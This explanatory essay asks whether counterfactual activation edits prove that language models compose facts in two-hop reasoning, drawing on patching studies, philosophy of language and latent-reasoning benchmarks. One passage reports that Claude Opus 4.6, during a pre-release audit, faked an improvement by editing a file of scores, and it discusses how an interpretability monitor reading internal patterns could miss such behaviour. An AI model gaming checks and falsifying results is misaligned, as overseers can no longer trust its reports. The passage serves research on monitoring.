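# Whether clean counterfactual edits show that a language model reasons compositionally

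## The question: what an edited answer is taken to prove

A language model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, although the word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they had found a pattern standing for "spider" inside one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it processed the sentence. When they swapped that pattern for the one standing for "ant" and changed nothing else in the model's internal state, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

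Many researchers take results like this as evidence that language models reason in steps, first working out which animal the sentence describes and then using that animal to find the number of legs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explicitly draws this inference, saying that the second step took its input from the place the researchers had edited and used whatever they put there. A sceptic could reply that webs, legs and the number eight appear together in a great deal of text, so a model could learn to go directly from the question to the answer without identifying the spider first. To judge whether the edit rules this out, readers need to know roughly how such a model computes and exactly what the researchers changed.

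### From text to answer in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for editing models without programming, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

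A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones, so the vector at "Dallas" can never depend on words that come after "Dallas". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, and a good deal of factual recall appears to happen there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the state after L layers as a sum, which (leaving out a rescaling step) looks like this:

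h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the MLP added at layer k. Because these terms are summed, what layer 10 writes is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it. The sum also lets several components push towards the same answer in parallel, so finding one does not mean finding them all.

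After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Each pass through the layers gives one token, so to write a longer text, the model appends that token to its input and runs again.

### Two-hop questions and latent reasoning

A two-hop question is one whose answer requires chaining two facts. For example, the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Dallas, which the question names, is the head entity. Texas, which it doesn't name, is the bridge entity, and Austin is the answer. In the sentence about legs, the description "the animal that spins webs" serves as the head entity and the spider is the bridge entity.

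A question can be phrased as two-hop but require the model to recall only one fact. When the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a set of two-hop questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), he tried to avoid phrases like "17th US president". Writers introduce Andrew Johnson this way so often that the phrase is almost another name for him, so a question about the 17th president's birthday leaves only the date to find.

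A model that writes out its steps in a chain of thought can split a two-hop question into two easy ones. It writes that Dallas is in Texas, and "Texas" is then part of its input on the next pass. In latent reasoning, the model answers without writing anything in between, so both steps have to happen in order during a single pass through the layers. Some layer has to put Texas, the bridge entity, into the residual stream early enough for a higher layer to add the capital of Texas. A model that has both facts will still fail to do this if the second fact isn't available above the layer where Texas appears.

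Models have become much better at answering two-hop questions. In Greenblatt's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them correctly with the help of meaningless filler text after each question, while the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly.

A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without using the year, either because its training text often put Johansson and the United States close together or because the United States is a good guess for such questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) attributes most, but not all, of the success observed in earlier models to two-hop answers that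 the models had memorised whole. This is why researchers are interested in changing something inside the model.

### What an edit does

An edit replaces part of the model's internal state during a run and lets the run continue. The usual experiment takes two prompts and three runs. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the vector at one layer and one position. She then runs the Colosseum prompt unedited as a baseline. Finally, she runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting the vector at that layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce it in that setting. If the answer stays "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts must be somewhere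 else. Researchers call this activation patching, or an interchange intervention, and they usually repeat it over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. For finer measurements, they track a score instead of the winning word, such as how far "Rome" leads "Paris" before and after the edit.

How much such an experiment proves depends on which layer the copied vector comes from. In the lowest layers, a vector holds little more than its own token, so copying it is like typing a different word. In the highest layers, the vector at the final position holds the finished prediction, so copying it carries the answer across. Neither edit provides evidence about an intermediate step. In the middle layers, the contents are mixed. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use to introduce their tool, translating the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" back into vocabulary gives "France" first and "Paris"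 third. Copying that state into the Colosseum prompt turns "Rome" into "Paris", but we cannot tell from the new answer alone whether the "France" or the "Paris" in the state caused the change.

Suppose a researcher applies the method to a two-hop question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" She pairs it with the same question about Miami and finds a place in the middle layers where she can replace Texas with Florida. The edit is clean if the model now answers the Dallas question with "Tallahassee" and nothing else changes. An answer of "Miami" or a jumble of words would show only that she had disturbed something in the model.

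Much of the evidence lies in the exactness of the edited answer. Random damage could produce any of thousands of wrong tokens and would hardly ever produce the capital of Florida. The spider example is weaker in this respect, because few numbers are plausible as a count of legs and 6 is already a natural second choice after 8 in the unedited model. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on fifty two-hop prompts, with randomly chosen replacements of the same kind, and those results are better evidence than the single case that everyone quotes.

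"Nothing else changes" can refer to the state itself or to the model's behaviour. The spider swap alters the vector only along the two directions that stand for "spider" and "ant", and the arithmetic of the edit guarantees that every component at right angles to them stays the same. There is no such guarantee for behaviour, so researchers have to check that exchanging Texas for Florida, for example, doesn't garble the model's grammar or alter its answers on unrelated matters. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called specificity, which is the share of the edit's total effect that falls on the target behaviour, where the total is the summed size of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours.

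### The argument in three premises

An edit that is clean in both senses shows that the model reasons in steps only if three premises also hold.

1. Selectivity: the edit changed the bridge value and nothing else that matters for the answer.
2. Same route: the edit acted through the route that produces the unedited answer.
3. Shared second step: that route applies a second step that is usable on any bridge entity.

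Therefore the model reasons compositionally. It computes the bridge entity from the head entity, then applies a second step to that entity, using the same second step for every question that needs it.

The selectivity assumption is false if the pattern for "ant" also contains a little of the answer 6, so that the edit inserts the new answer directly. The same-route assumption is false if the model normally gets to 8 without using "spider", and the edit activates another path that normally contributes almost nothing. The shared-second-step assumption is false if the model follows the bridge with separate associations, one for each question, that happen to respond to the new value.

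The first half of the conclusion follows almost immediately from selectivity and same route. The prompt does not contain the word "Texas", so if the ordinary answer depends on an internal state that stands for Texas, the model must have derived that state from the prompt. The second half, about a shared step, depends on the last premise. A single edit cannot establish that premise because it tests only one replacement in one question.

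In its summary, Anthropic replies to two doubts closely related to these premises. One is that a pattern such as "spider" could follow the answer without affecting it, as a scoreboard follows a game. Anthropic argues that, if so, changing the pattern would not have changed the answer. This argument answers the doubt, but it shows only that the pattern can cause the answer. The same-route premise makes the stronger claim that the pattern does cause the answer when nobody interferes. A component may be able to cause an answer without doing so in an unedited run. Barez and colleagues warn that many behaviours of language models depend on several redundant pathways, and that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway while missing others. They estimate that the components researchers single out as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in it.

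The other doubt is whether the model keeps a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The Anthropic researchers made the same France-to-China edit in four prompts, and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to fit China. According to the summary, if the copies were separate, the edit would have affected at most one answer. So several questions draw on one representation of the country. The argument needs a slightly different kind of sharing, in which one "capital of" step works on France, China and untested countries, however the question leads to them.

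### What depends on the answer

A model that composes facts can have far less to learn than one that memorizes each answer. For example, a model might learn about 1,000 cities, 50 states and 20 attributes of each state, such as its capital, motto and flower. If it composes, it needs 1,000 facts that place cities in states and another 1,000 about the states themselves. If it goes straight from the city and the attribute to the answer, it needs 20,000 associations. If the training text then mentions one more city and gives only its state, the composing model can answer all 20 questions about that city, while the other model has to learn each answer from further text. The two models would perform alike on questions that the training text covers well but differ on new combinations, which is where people most want to know what a model will do.

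The question also bears on whether outsiders can read a model's hidden steps. Anthropic wants to use the patterns it edits to see what a model is considering but not writing. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model faked an improvement by editing a file of scores, and the researchers' readout showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Such a reading is valuable if the word represents a step that leads to the behaviour. If the same-route premise fails, the word can be present, and editing it can even change the output, while the behaviour comes from a part of the computation that the monitor does not cover.

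## Composition, lookup and the cases in between

Pairing 100 cities, spread evenly over 10 states, with 5 attributes of each city's state, such as its capital or its flower, gives 500 two-hop questions. A model could answer all of them correctly in two ways.

In joint lookup, the model goes from the head entity and the relation (the attribute that the question asks for) straight to the answer. It stores one association per case. "Dallas, capital" leads to Austin, "Houston, capital" leads to Austin through a separate entry, and "Dallas, flower" leads to the bluebonnet through yet another, so the whole table has 100 × 5 = 500 entries. In composition, the model computes the bridge entity from the head entity and then applies to the bridge a second step that is the same for every question needing it. That takes 100 entries to place the cities in states and 10 × 5 = 50 for the attributes of the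 states, or 150 in all. In symbols, with T for the joint table, f for the first step and g for the second:

joint lookup: answer = T(head, relation)

composition: bridge = f(head), then answer = g(bridge, relation)

Composition and lookup give the same 500 answers, so their definitions depend on what causes those answers. Under composition, the head entity affects the answer only through the bridge. Once the model has Texas as the bridge, it makes no difference whether the question mentioned Dallas or Houston.

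The difference shows when a fact changes. If Texas moved its capital to Waco, a composing model would need one new entry, and it would then give the new capital for all ten Texan cities it knows. A model with a joint table would need ten. If it learned only some of them, it could give Waco when asked about Dallas but still give Austin when asked about Houston.

Composition does not always save space. With a single attribute per state, the joint table needs 100 entries, while the composed system needs 110. A model that also answers one-hop questions has to store the facts about cities and states anyway, but it could answer two-hop questions from a separate table.

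In each hop, the model looks up a fact, such as that Dallas is in Texas or that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than working it out. A sceptic who says that the model "only looks things up" is therefore right whether or not it composes those facts. Composition depends on whether the model uses the same entry for the capital of Texas for questions that start from Dallas, Houston and a university in Lubbock.

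Research on one-hop questions suggests what such a shared step could look like. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studies models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. It builds on an earlier finding that a model recalling a fact first forms an "argument" and then passes it to an "implicit function" that gives the answer. In the prompt "As we all know, the capital of X is", the argument is the country X. A model that composes would first derive the bridge entity from the head entity, then pass it to this same function.

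Sharing can also be partial. A model might store one set of state capitals for questions that start from cities and another for questions that start from universities. It would then compute the bridge in both cases, but correcting one set would leave the other out of date.

### Where the criterion comes from

Philosophers of language faced the same problem when they asked what a speaker knows when they understand a sentence. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Gareth Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and the predicate "F" means bald, so "Fa" is true if John is bald. A speaker who knew the meaning of each of the 100 sentences separately would understand exactly the same sentences as one who knew the twenty words and how to combine them.

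Evans held that the speakers nevertheless differ, because different underlying states cause their understanding. Wright (1986) quotes the passage in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The speaker who knows the words has 20 such states. Two of them explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each helps to explain her reaction to ten sentences. The speaker who knows the sentences singly has 100 states, one for each sentence. Evans named two kinds of evidence that would distinguish the two speakers. A speaker who knows the words can understand a new sentence made of familiar words, and if she loses one sentence through illness or forgetting, she tends to lose the others that contain the same word.

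Wright agreed that such evidence would be significant but doubted that it favours a theory about the meanings of words. One could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single state of the brain plays a part in every sentence containing "a". This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but a weaker one to an argument about two-hop questions, which requires the shared cause but no theory of what makes that cause a piece of knowledge.

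Evans also noticed that the theory of the word-by-word speaker has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how they combine. He gave the speaker only 20 states, because anyone with the right dispositions towards names and predicates already combines them correctly. Similarly, a network may compose facts just by using the output of one step as the input to the next, so a researcher who has found the stored facts about cities and the stored facts about states need not expect to find a separate component that combines them.

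Martin Davies, who took up Evans's example in 1987, required the theory's structure to match the causal structure of the speaker's understanding. If the theory derives ten sentence meanings from one axiom, the speaker's understanding of those sentences must have a common causal explanation. Davies also saw that a common cause is not enough. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his counterexample, in which a speaker stores each of the 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. When part of the supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with a certain name or a certain predicate, as if she had forgotten a word. But she never had separate knowledge of the words. The cells fail together because they share a nutrient supply, regardless of what information they contain.

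Davies therefore turned to revision. Suppose the speaker learns that "F" means tall rather than bald. If she has one entry for "F", all ten sentences change together, but if she uses the grid, she has to rewrite ten cells. The blog post expresses doubt that this settles the matter, since someone could perhaps invent a supply system that imitates revision too. Even so, the revision test is harder to pass by accident than the loss test. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies is similarly careful about patients with brain damage, some of whom lose one ability and keep another while others show the reverse. He calls the step from such cases to separate mental systems an "inference to the best, not the only possible, explanation". The same caution applies when researchers delete part of a network and infer its structure from what stops working.

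In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and argued that it arises because thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recombine. They were criticizing connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose only memory is the strength of the connections between them. Transformers belong to the same broad family. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could carry out the operations of a system that recombines symbols, but they denied that a network without such symbols could explain why thought is systematic.

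Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that this misdescribes connectionism, because its supporters had made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out a dilemma that can serve as a reply. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of thought, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. This reply protects Fodor and Pylyshyn's position in the debate about minds, but it doesn't affect the question about two-hop answers, because a network that implements composition is still composing.

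Their argument does supply a useful test, which is to ask the model about a new city. A model with a complete joint table will seem perfectly systematic, but only because every entry happens to be filled in. The table has no entries for a new city, so these questions distinguish lookup from composition.

Language models have often fallen short of this ideal. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models 18 kinds of two-step task, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. Even when the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could do both steps separately, it failed to combine them in 20 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a smaller set of tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. Such failures don't prove joint lookup, because a model that composes also fails when the bridge appears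 too late.

### Answers by addition

A model can also reach an answer by summing loose associations, with no ordered steps. This is additive association. To find the capital of France, it would add "French things" to "capital cities" and choose whatever scores highest on the total. In symbols:

score(answer) = u(entity, answer) + v(relation, answer)

Suppose "Dallas" activates an internal state for Texan things that adds 3 points each to Austin, Houston and the bluebonnet, and "capital" adds 3 points each to Austin, Sacramento and Tallahassee. Austin gets 6 and everything else gets 3 or less. If a researcher replaces the internal state for Texan things with one for Californian things, Sacramento gets 6 and Austin drops to 3. The edit is clean, although the model never applied "capital of" to Texas.

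Additive association even meets Evans's criterion, since each sum uses two states and many questions share each state. Unlike composition, however, addition does not depend on the order of its terms. A person's father's mother and mother's father are different people, but the questions about them contain the same relations. A model that only adds what it associates with "mother", "father" and the person will therefore give each candidate the same score on both questions, while a model that composes applies the relations in order and can tell the grandmother from the grandfather.

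The nearest evidence that real models do something like this comes from the experiments by Khandelwal and Pavlick. For each task, they tried to get from the vector for the input to the vector for the answer by adding one fixed vector, the same for every example:

answer ≈ input + t

They fitted t on 100 examples and measured how closely the sums matched the answers on the rest. They also looked in the model's layers for a readable trace of the middle term. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the better one fixed vector fitted a task, the weaker the trace tended to be, with an r² of 0.65 (an r² of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The opposite was nearly always readable in the layers when the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, but the director almost never was when it went from a film to the director's year of birth.

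These results are consistent with additive association but don't establish it. A fixed vector that links inputs to answers describes how their vectors are arranged, but the model may not compute the answers by adding it. Where no trace was found, the model may still represent the director in a form the readout can't detect. Still, the split between tasks suggests that one model uses different methods for questions with the same logical form. The trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so accuracy was a poor guide to which method the model used.

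### A bridge that brings its attributes along

In the next intermediate case, a model's internal state for Texas may include Austin, the bluebonnet and everything else the model associates with Texas as soon as that state forms. The second hop then only has to select the requested attribute.

Whether this counts as composition depends on what triggers the attributes. If the model adds them whenever it reaches Texas, regardless of the city it started from, it stores them once per state. The 150 entries are then enough, and cities in the same state share the second step, even though that step happens before the model has used the word "capital". But "Dallas" might instead trigger Texas, Austin and the rest as one bundle, and "Houston" might trigger its own copy of that bundle. That would be a joint table with a selection step at the end, and it would take 100 × 6 = 600 entries, counting the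 state itself.

An edit can easily fail to distinguish these cases. If a researcher copies in the model's whole internal state from a question about San Francisco, the attributes of California come with it and the answer changes to Sacramento in both cases. If she changes only the part that stands for Texas, after the model has added the attributes, Austin stays in place and the answer may not change in either case. To tell the cases apart, she needs to make a narrow edit at an earlier layer, after the model has reached Texas but before it has added anything else. The edit will then produce the Californian attributes only if the model gets its attributes from the U.S. state.

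In an experiment by Khandelwal and Pavlick, a copied state seems to have carried more than the middle term. They took a state from a run where the task was to give the German for a word's opposite, and copied it into a run where the task was to give the Spanish for another word's opposite. On average, the score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The score for the first word's opposite in Spanish rose by 0.20, as one would expect if the state contained that opposite. But the score for the same opposite in German rose by 0.24, so the state also contained either some of the finished German answer or an instruction to translate into German.

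### Two routes at once

A model can also use a shortcut and composition together, as Anthropic's researchers have found in Claude. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the contributions simply sum:

score(answer) = shortcut's contribution + composed route's contribution

Suppose that on the Dallas question the shortcut gives Austin 4 points, the composed route gives it 1, and neither gives Sacramento any. A researcher swaps Texas for California at natural strength, meaning the new pattern is as strong as the old one. The shortcut doesn't depend on the bridge, so it still gives Austin 4 points. The composed route gives its 1 point to Sacramento, and Austin wins 4 to 1. If the researcher makes the California pattern five times as strong, the composed route gives Sacramento 5 points and the answer flips, 5 to 4.

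In another model, the shortcut contributes 1 point and the composed route contributes 4. Without an edit, the two models are indistinguishable, since Austin gets 5 points in both. But in this model, a swap at natural strength is enough to change the answer, because Sacramento then gets 4 points and Austin gets 1.

| Edit on the Dallas question | Shortcut 4, composed route 1 | Shortcut 1, composed route 4 |
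|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 5, Sacramento 0 | Austin 5, Sacramento 0 |
| Texas swapped for California, natural strength | Austin 4, Sacramento 1 | Austin 1, Sacramento 4 |
| Same swap, five times as strong | Austin 4, Sacramento 5 | Austin 1, Sacramento 20 |
| Texas deleted | Austin 4, Sacramento 0 | Austin 1, Sacramento 0 |

A researcher who tried only the fivefold swap would get Sacramento from both models and might conclude that both compose. Finding the strength at which the answer flips is more informative. If the shortcut contributes s and the composed route c, a swap of strength k succeeds when k × c is greater than s, so the threshold is s/c. That is 4 in the first column of scores and 0.25 in the second. Real networks rescale their vectors and don't respond in exact proportion, so a measured threshold shows only roughly how the two routes balance.

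Deleting Texas measures how much of the normal answer depends on it. Austin loses 1 of its 5 points in the model that relies mostly on the shortcut and 4 of its 5 in the model that relies mostly on composition. The answer stays Austin in both models because no other city has any points, so a researcher who recorded only the winning word would miss the difference. If Austin and Sacramento were the only candidates, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities would give Austin 98% in the first model and 73% in the second. If Houston also had 2 points of its own for being a famous Texan city, deleting Texas would change the second model's answer to Houston.

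A model may have a composed route and hardly use it. Any model that can complete "The capital of California is" has some path from California to Sacramento. It may still answer the Dallas question from a joint table, leaving that path almost unused until an edit writes California into the state and activates it. Researchers have found such dormant routes in real networks.

### Which tests each system passes

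A clean edit rules out a pure joint table keyed on the head entity. Such a table takes "Dallas" and "capital" as its input and has no entry that starts from Texas, so changing only the bridge value, however strongly, leaves the answer as Austin. The edit must be confined to the bridge value, because a copied state that already contains "Sacramento" can change the answer in any system.

The other systems can all produce the edited answer under some conditions, so telling them apart requires further tests. The table below assumes edits that change only the bridge value. A new city is one that the model knows only by its state. The shortcut contributes nothing for such a city, so even a weak composed route can supply the answer. The revision test changes a state's capital in one place and checks every question that depends on it.

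| System | Swapping the bridge changes the answer | Deleting the bridge costs the answer half its score or more | Answers correctly about a new city | One revision reaches every question | Tells "father's mother" from "mother's father" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure joint table | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Separate bundle of attributes for each city | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Additive association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
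| Shortcut 4, composed route 1 | Only above four times natural strength | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortcut 1, composed route 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge with a separate second step for each kind of question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bridge that brings its attributes along, stored once per state | Yes, before the attributes appear | Yes, before the attributes appear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
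| Pure composition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

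## Two-hop benchmarks and the ways to pass them without composing

The simplest test of composition needs no access to a model's internal state. A researcher asks the model for two facts separately, then asks a question that chains them, and counts how often the model fails although it knows both. Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) named this failure rate the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*:

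compositionality gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly ÷ two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows

If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions and answers 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Among the GPT-3 models that Press and colleagues tested, accuracy rose faster with model size on single facts than on questions that chain two facts, so the gap did not shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap persists in more recent models.

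Press and colleagues built a dataset called Compositional Celebrities. Each question links a celebrity's country or year of birth to a second fact, such as the country's calling code or the winner of that year's Masters golf tournament. People rarely write about the calling code of a celebrity's native country, so it seemed that a model could only answer such a question correctly by composing the two facts.

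The gap is a sound measure of failures. Treating correct answers as evidence of composition is riskier, because a model can often reach the right answer without using the bridge entity.

### Ways to be right without the bridge

Yang and colleagues count a question as open to a shortcut if a model could answer it correctly from a version that leaves out the head entity or the relation linking that entity to the bridge.

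A model can use a shortcut to answer the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics, either by associating the head entity, Johansson, directly with the answer or by guessing a common answer. Guessing can work even when the question names no head entity. For example, Alibaba's model Qwen 2 72B completed a sentence about who won the Masters "in the person's birth year" with Jack Nicklaus, who is a good guess because he won the tournament six times.

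A model can also answer from part of a name. If asked for the anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, it can answer "The Star-Spangled Banner" without knowing anything about the university, because "Washington" and the anthem appear together so often. Sometimes a different fact about the head entity gives the same answer, as with Johansson, who was herself born in the United States.

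Other shortcuts come from the form of the questions. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a study in which models had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out steps. The models often treated the operations as if their order didn't matter, which is like confusing a father's mother with a mother's father. Ignoring the order worked when the problems followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

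Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents containing both the celebrity's name and the answer to each question in Compositional Celebrities. They found at least one for 85% of the 8,693 questions. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

Such a count measures a model's opportunity to pass without composing, but it gives little evidence of whether the model does so. The count was also 100% for questions about the country's latitude, rounded to a whole number, but a long article about a celebrity will contain many small numbers for unrelated reasons. Still, the assumption that nobody had written the combinations down was wrong for most of the dataset.

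### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, with 7,232 questions of 17 kinds, starting from about 100,000 candidates. To prevent direct associations, they searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and dropped every question where any name for the head entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. That left about 32,000 questions. They then reduced the number of questions whose bridge was a year, which outnumbered the rest.

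The researchers guarded against partial matches by asking two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess a country from the name of a university or person alone. They removed the question if either model guessed correctly. Natalie Portman's name passed this filter because it gives no hint that she was born in Israel. The researchers also removed questions where a second fact pointed to the same answer, as in the Johansson example.

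Guessing is harder to remove in advance because it depends on the model. The researchers avoided relations with few possible answers, such as blood types. Then, whenever a model answered a two-hop question correctly, they asked it again without the head entity. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born, which was 1921. Qwen 2 72B correctly answered Albert Einstein. But it gave the same answer when the sentence began only "In the year" and didn't mention Balke, so the researchers excluded the question for that model.

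They also excluded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several candidates. What remains gives the measure they call latent composability:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly ÷ two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows

Without the exclusions, latent composability would be 100% minus the compositionality gap. Suppose a model knows the facts behind 100 questions and answers 40 of them correctly, but could have guessed 10 of the 40. Excluding those 10 gives a latent composability of 30 out of 90, or 33%. The measure is strict because some of the 10 may have been real compositions that happened to end in a popular answer, while every failure stays in the denominator.

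The models' average score was about three times as high on a comparison set that had almost the same mix of questions but no filters to guard against shortcuts.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two with the most correct answers did very well when the bridge entity was a country and badly when it was a year.

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
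|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The high overall scores mostly reflect the dataset's narrow range of questions, since 6,975 of the 7,232 have a year as the intermediate answer. Only 166 have a country as the intermediate answer, and 101 of those ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

The measure includes only questions whose two facts the model knows, so missing facts can't explain the low scores. The models are also able to combine the facts. GPT-4o did so correctly in 92.8% of cases when it could write out its steps. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing the steps out did not help, and the model scored 6.1%. Size helped only slightly, with GPT-4o beating the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on questions that both could be scored on.

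Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear in combination more often in training, which gives models more practice at composing them. Another possible explanation is additive association. One of their examples asks for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, which is Cambodia's "Nokor Reach". Even if no document mentions both the university and the anthem, each can appear alongside Phnom Penh and the Khmer language. A model could then get the answer by adding "Cambodian things" to "national anthems". Years have far fewer such shared associations. The musician Ryan Cayabyab was born in 1954, the year Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but little else connects the two men. Models that relied on addition would do well on countries and badly on years, which is the pattern in the table.

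### What filtering cannot guarantee

The developers of most of these models don't publish their training text, so Yang and colleagues used public collections instead. For the country questions, they also checked whether Google Search could find the head entity and the answer on one page. Removing the pairs it found lowered the scores by only 3% of their value on average, across the five models with enough questions left to measure. The models could also have trained on artificial text that was generated from a database of facts and might contain these pairs. The researchers think this unlikely, because such training should have raised the latent scores too.

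OLMo 7B, a small open model, allows a stricter check because its developers released its training text in the order used for training. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts at some point in training, the head entity and answer never appeared together in a training sequence, and the model showed no sign of guessing. OLMo answered 13 of the 110 correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after learning both facts. We would expect this order if the model composes the facts, but 12 cases are few, and an additive model would also need to learn both facts first.

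A harder benchmark isn't necessarily better at detecting composition. *REALHOP* (2026) makes this point about a different kind of test, in which the model must connect facts across documents it is given. Its remedy is to delete a document that a step requires and see whether the model can still answer. Researchers who study latent reasoning can't do this, because the facts are in the model's weights. They can remove the head entity from the question, as Yang and colleagues did, but the closest equivalent to removing the middle fact is editing the model's internal state.

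### Chaining facts through numbers

Ryan Greenblatt's test from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoids common associations in another way. Most of its questions use a number to connect unrelated facts. In one, the model must name the person who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Other questions get the number from someone's age at death or a U.S. state's number of representatives in Congress, and the answer is a state motto or a Miss America winner.

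Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. To check that the questions were fair, he let Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing, and it answered 96.8% of them correctly. It also got 99.7% of the individual facts right. The models did much worse when they had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
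| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Both methods give the model more positions at which to process the question, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones, but neither adds information or layers. The gain therefore suggests that the models often had the necessary facts but could not combine them without the extra tokens.

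All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which is worse than one would expect if every hop carried the same risk of error. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by a little over 40% between two hops and three, and another fall of that size would have left it at about 20%. The drop to chance looks more like a limit on how many steps fit into one pass, although the longer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

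A related experiment shows how much one dependent step can lower accuracy. Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 gave the right sum 85.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. He then asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

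Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt tried to prevent it by starting the model's reply himself, and he marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. But the service he used might sometimes have withheld the reasoning. He puts the chance that this greatly inflated the Gemini scores at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support his estimate, because a model that was reasoning in writing should have answered many of those correctly too.

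### GPT-6 Astra and looping

By September 2026, the limit on hops had risen. Rohan Subramani gave 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. He estimates that Astra can manage roughly four to five hops, even when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol.

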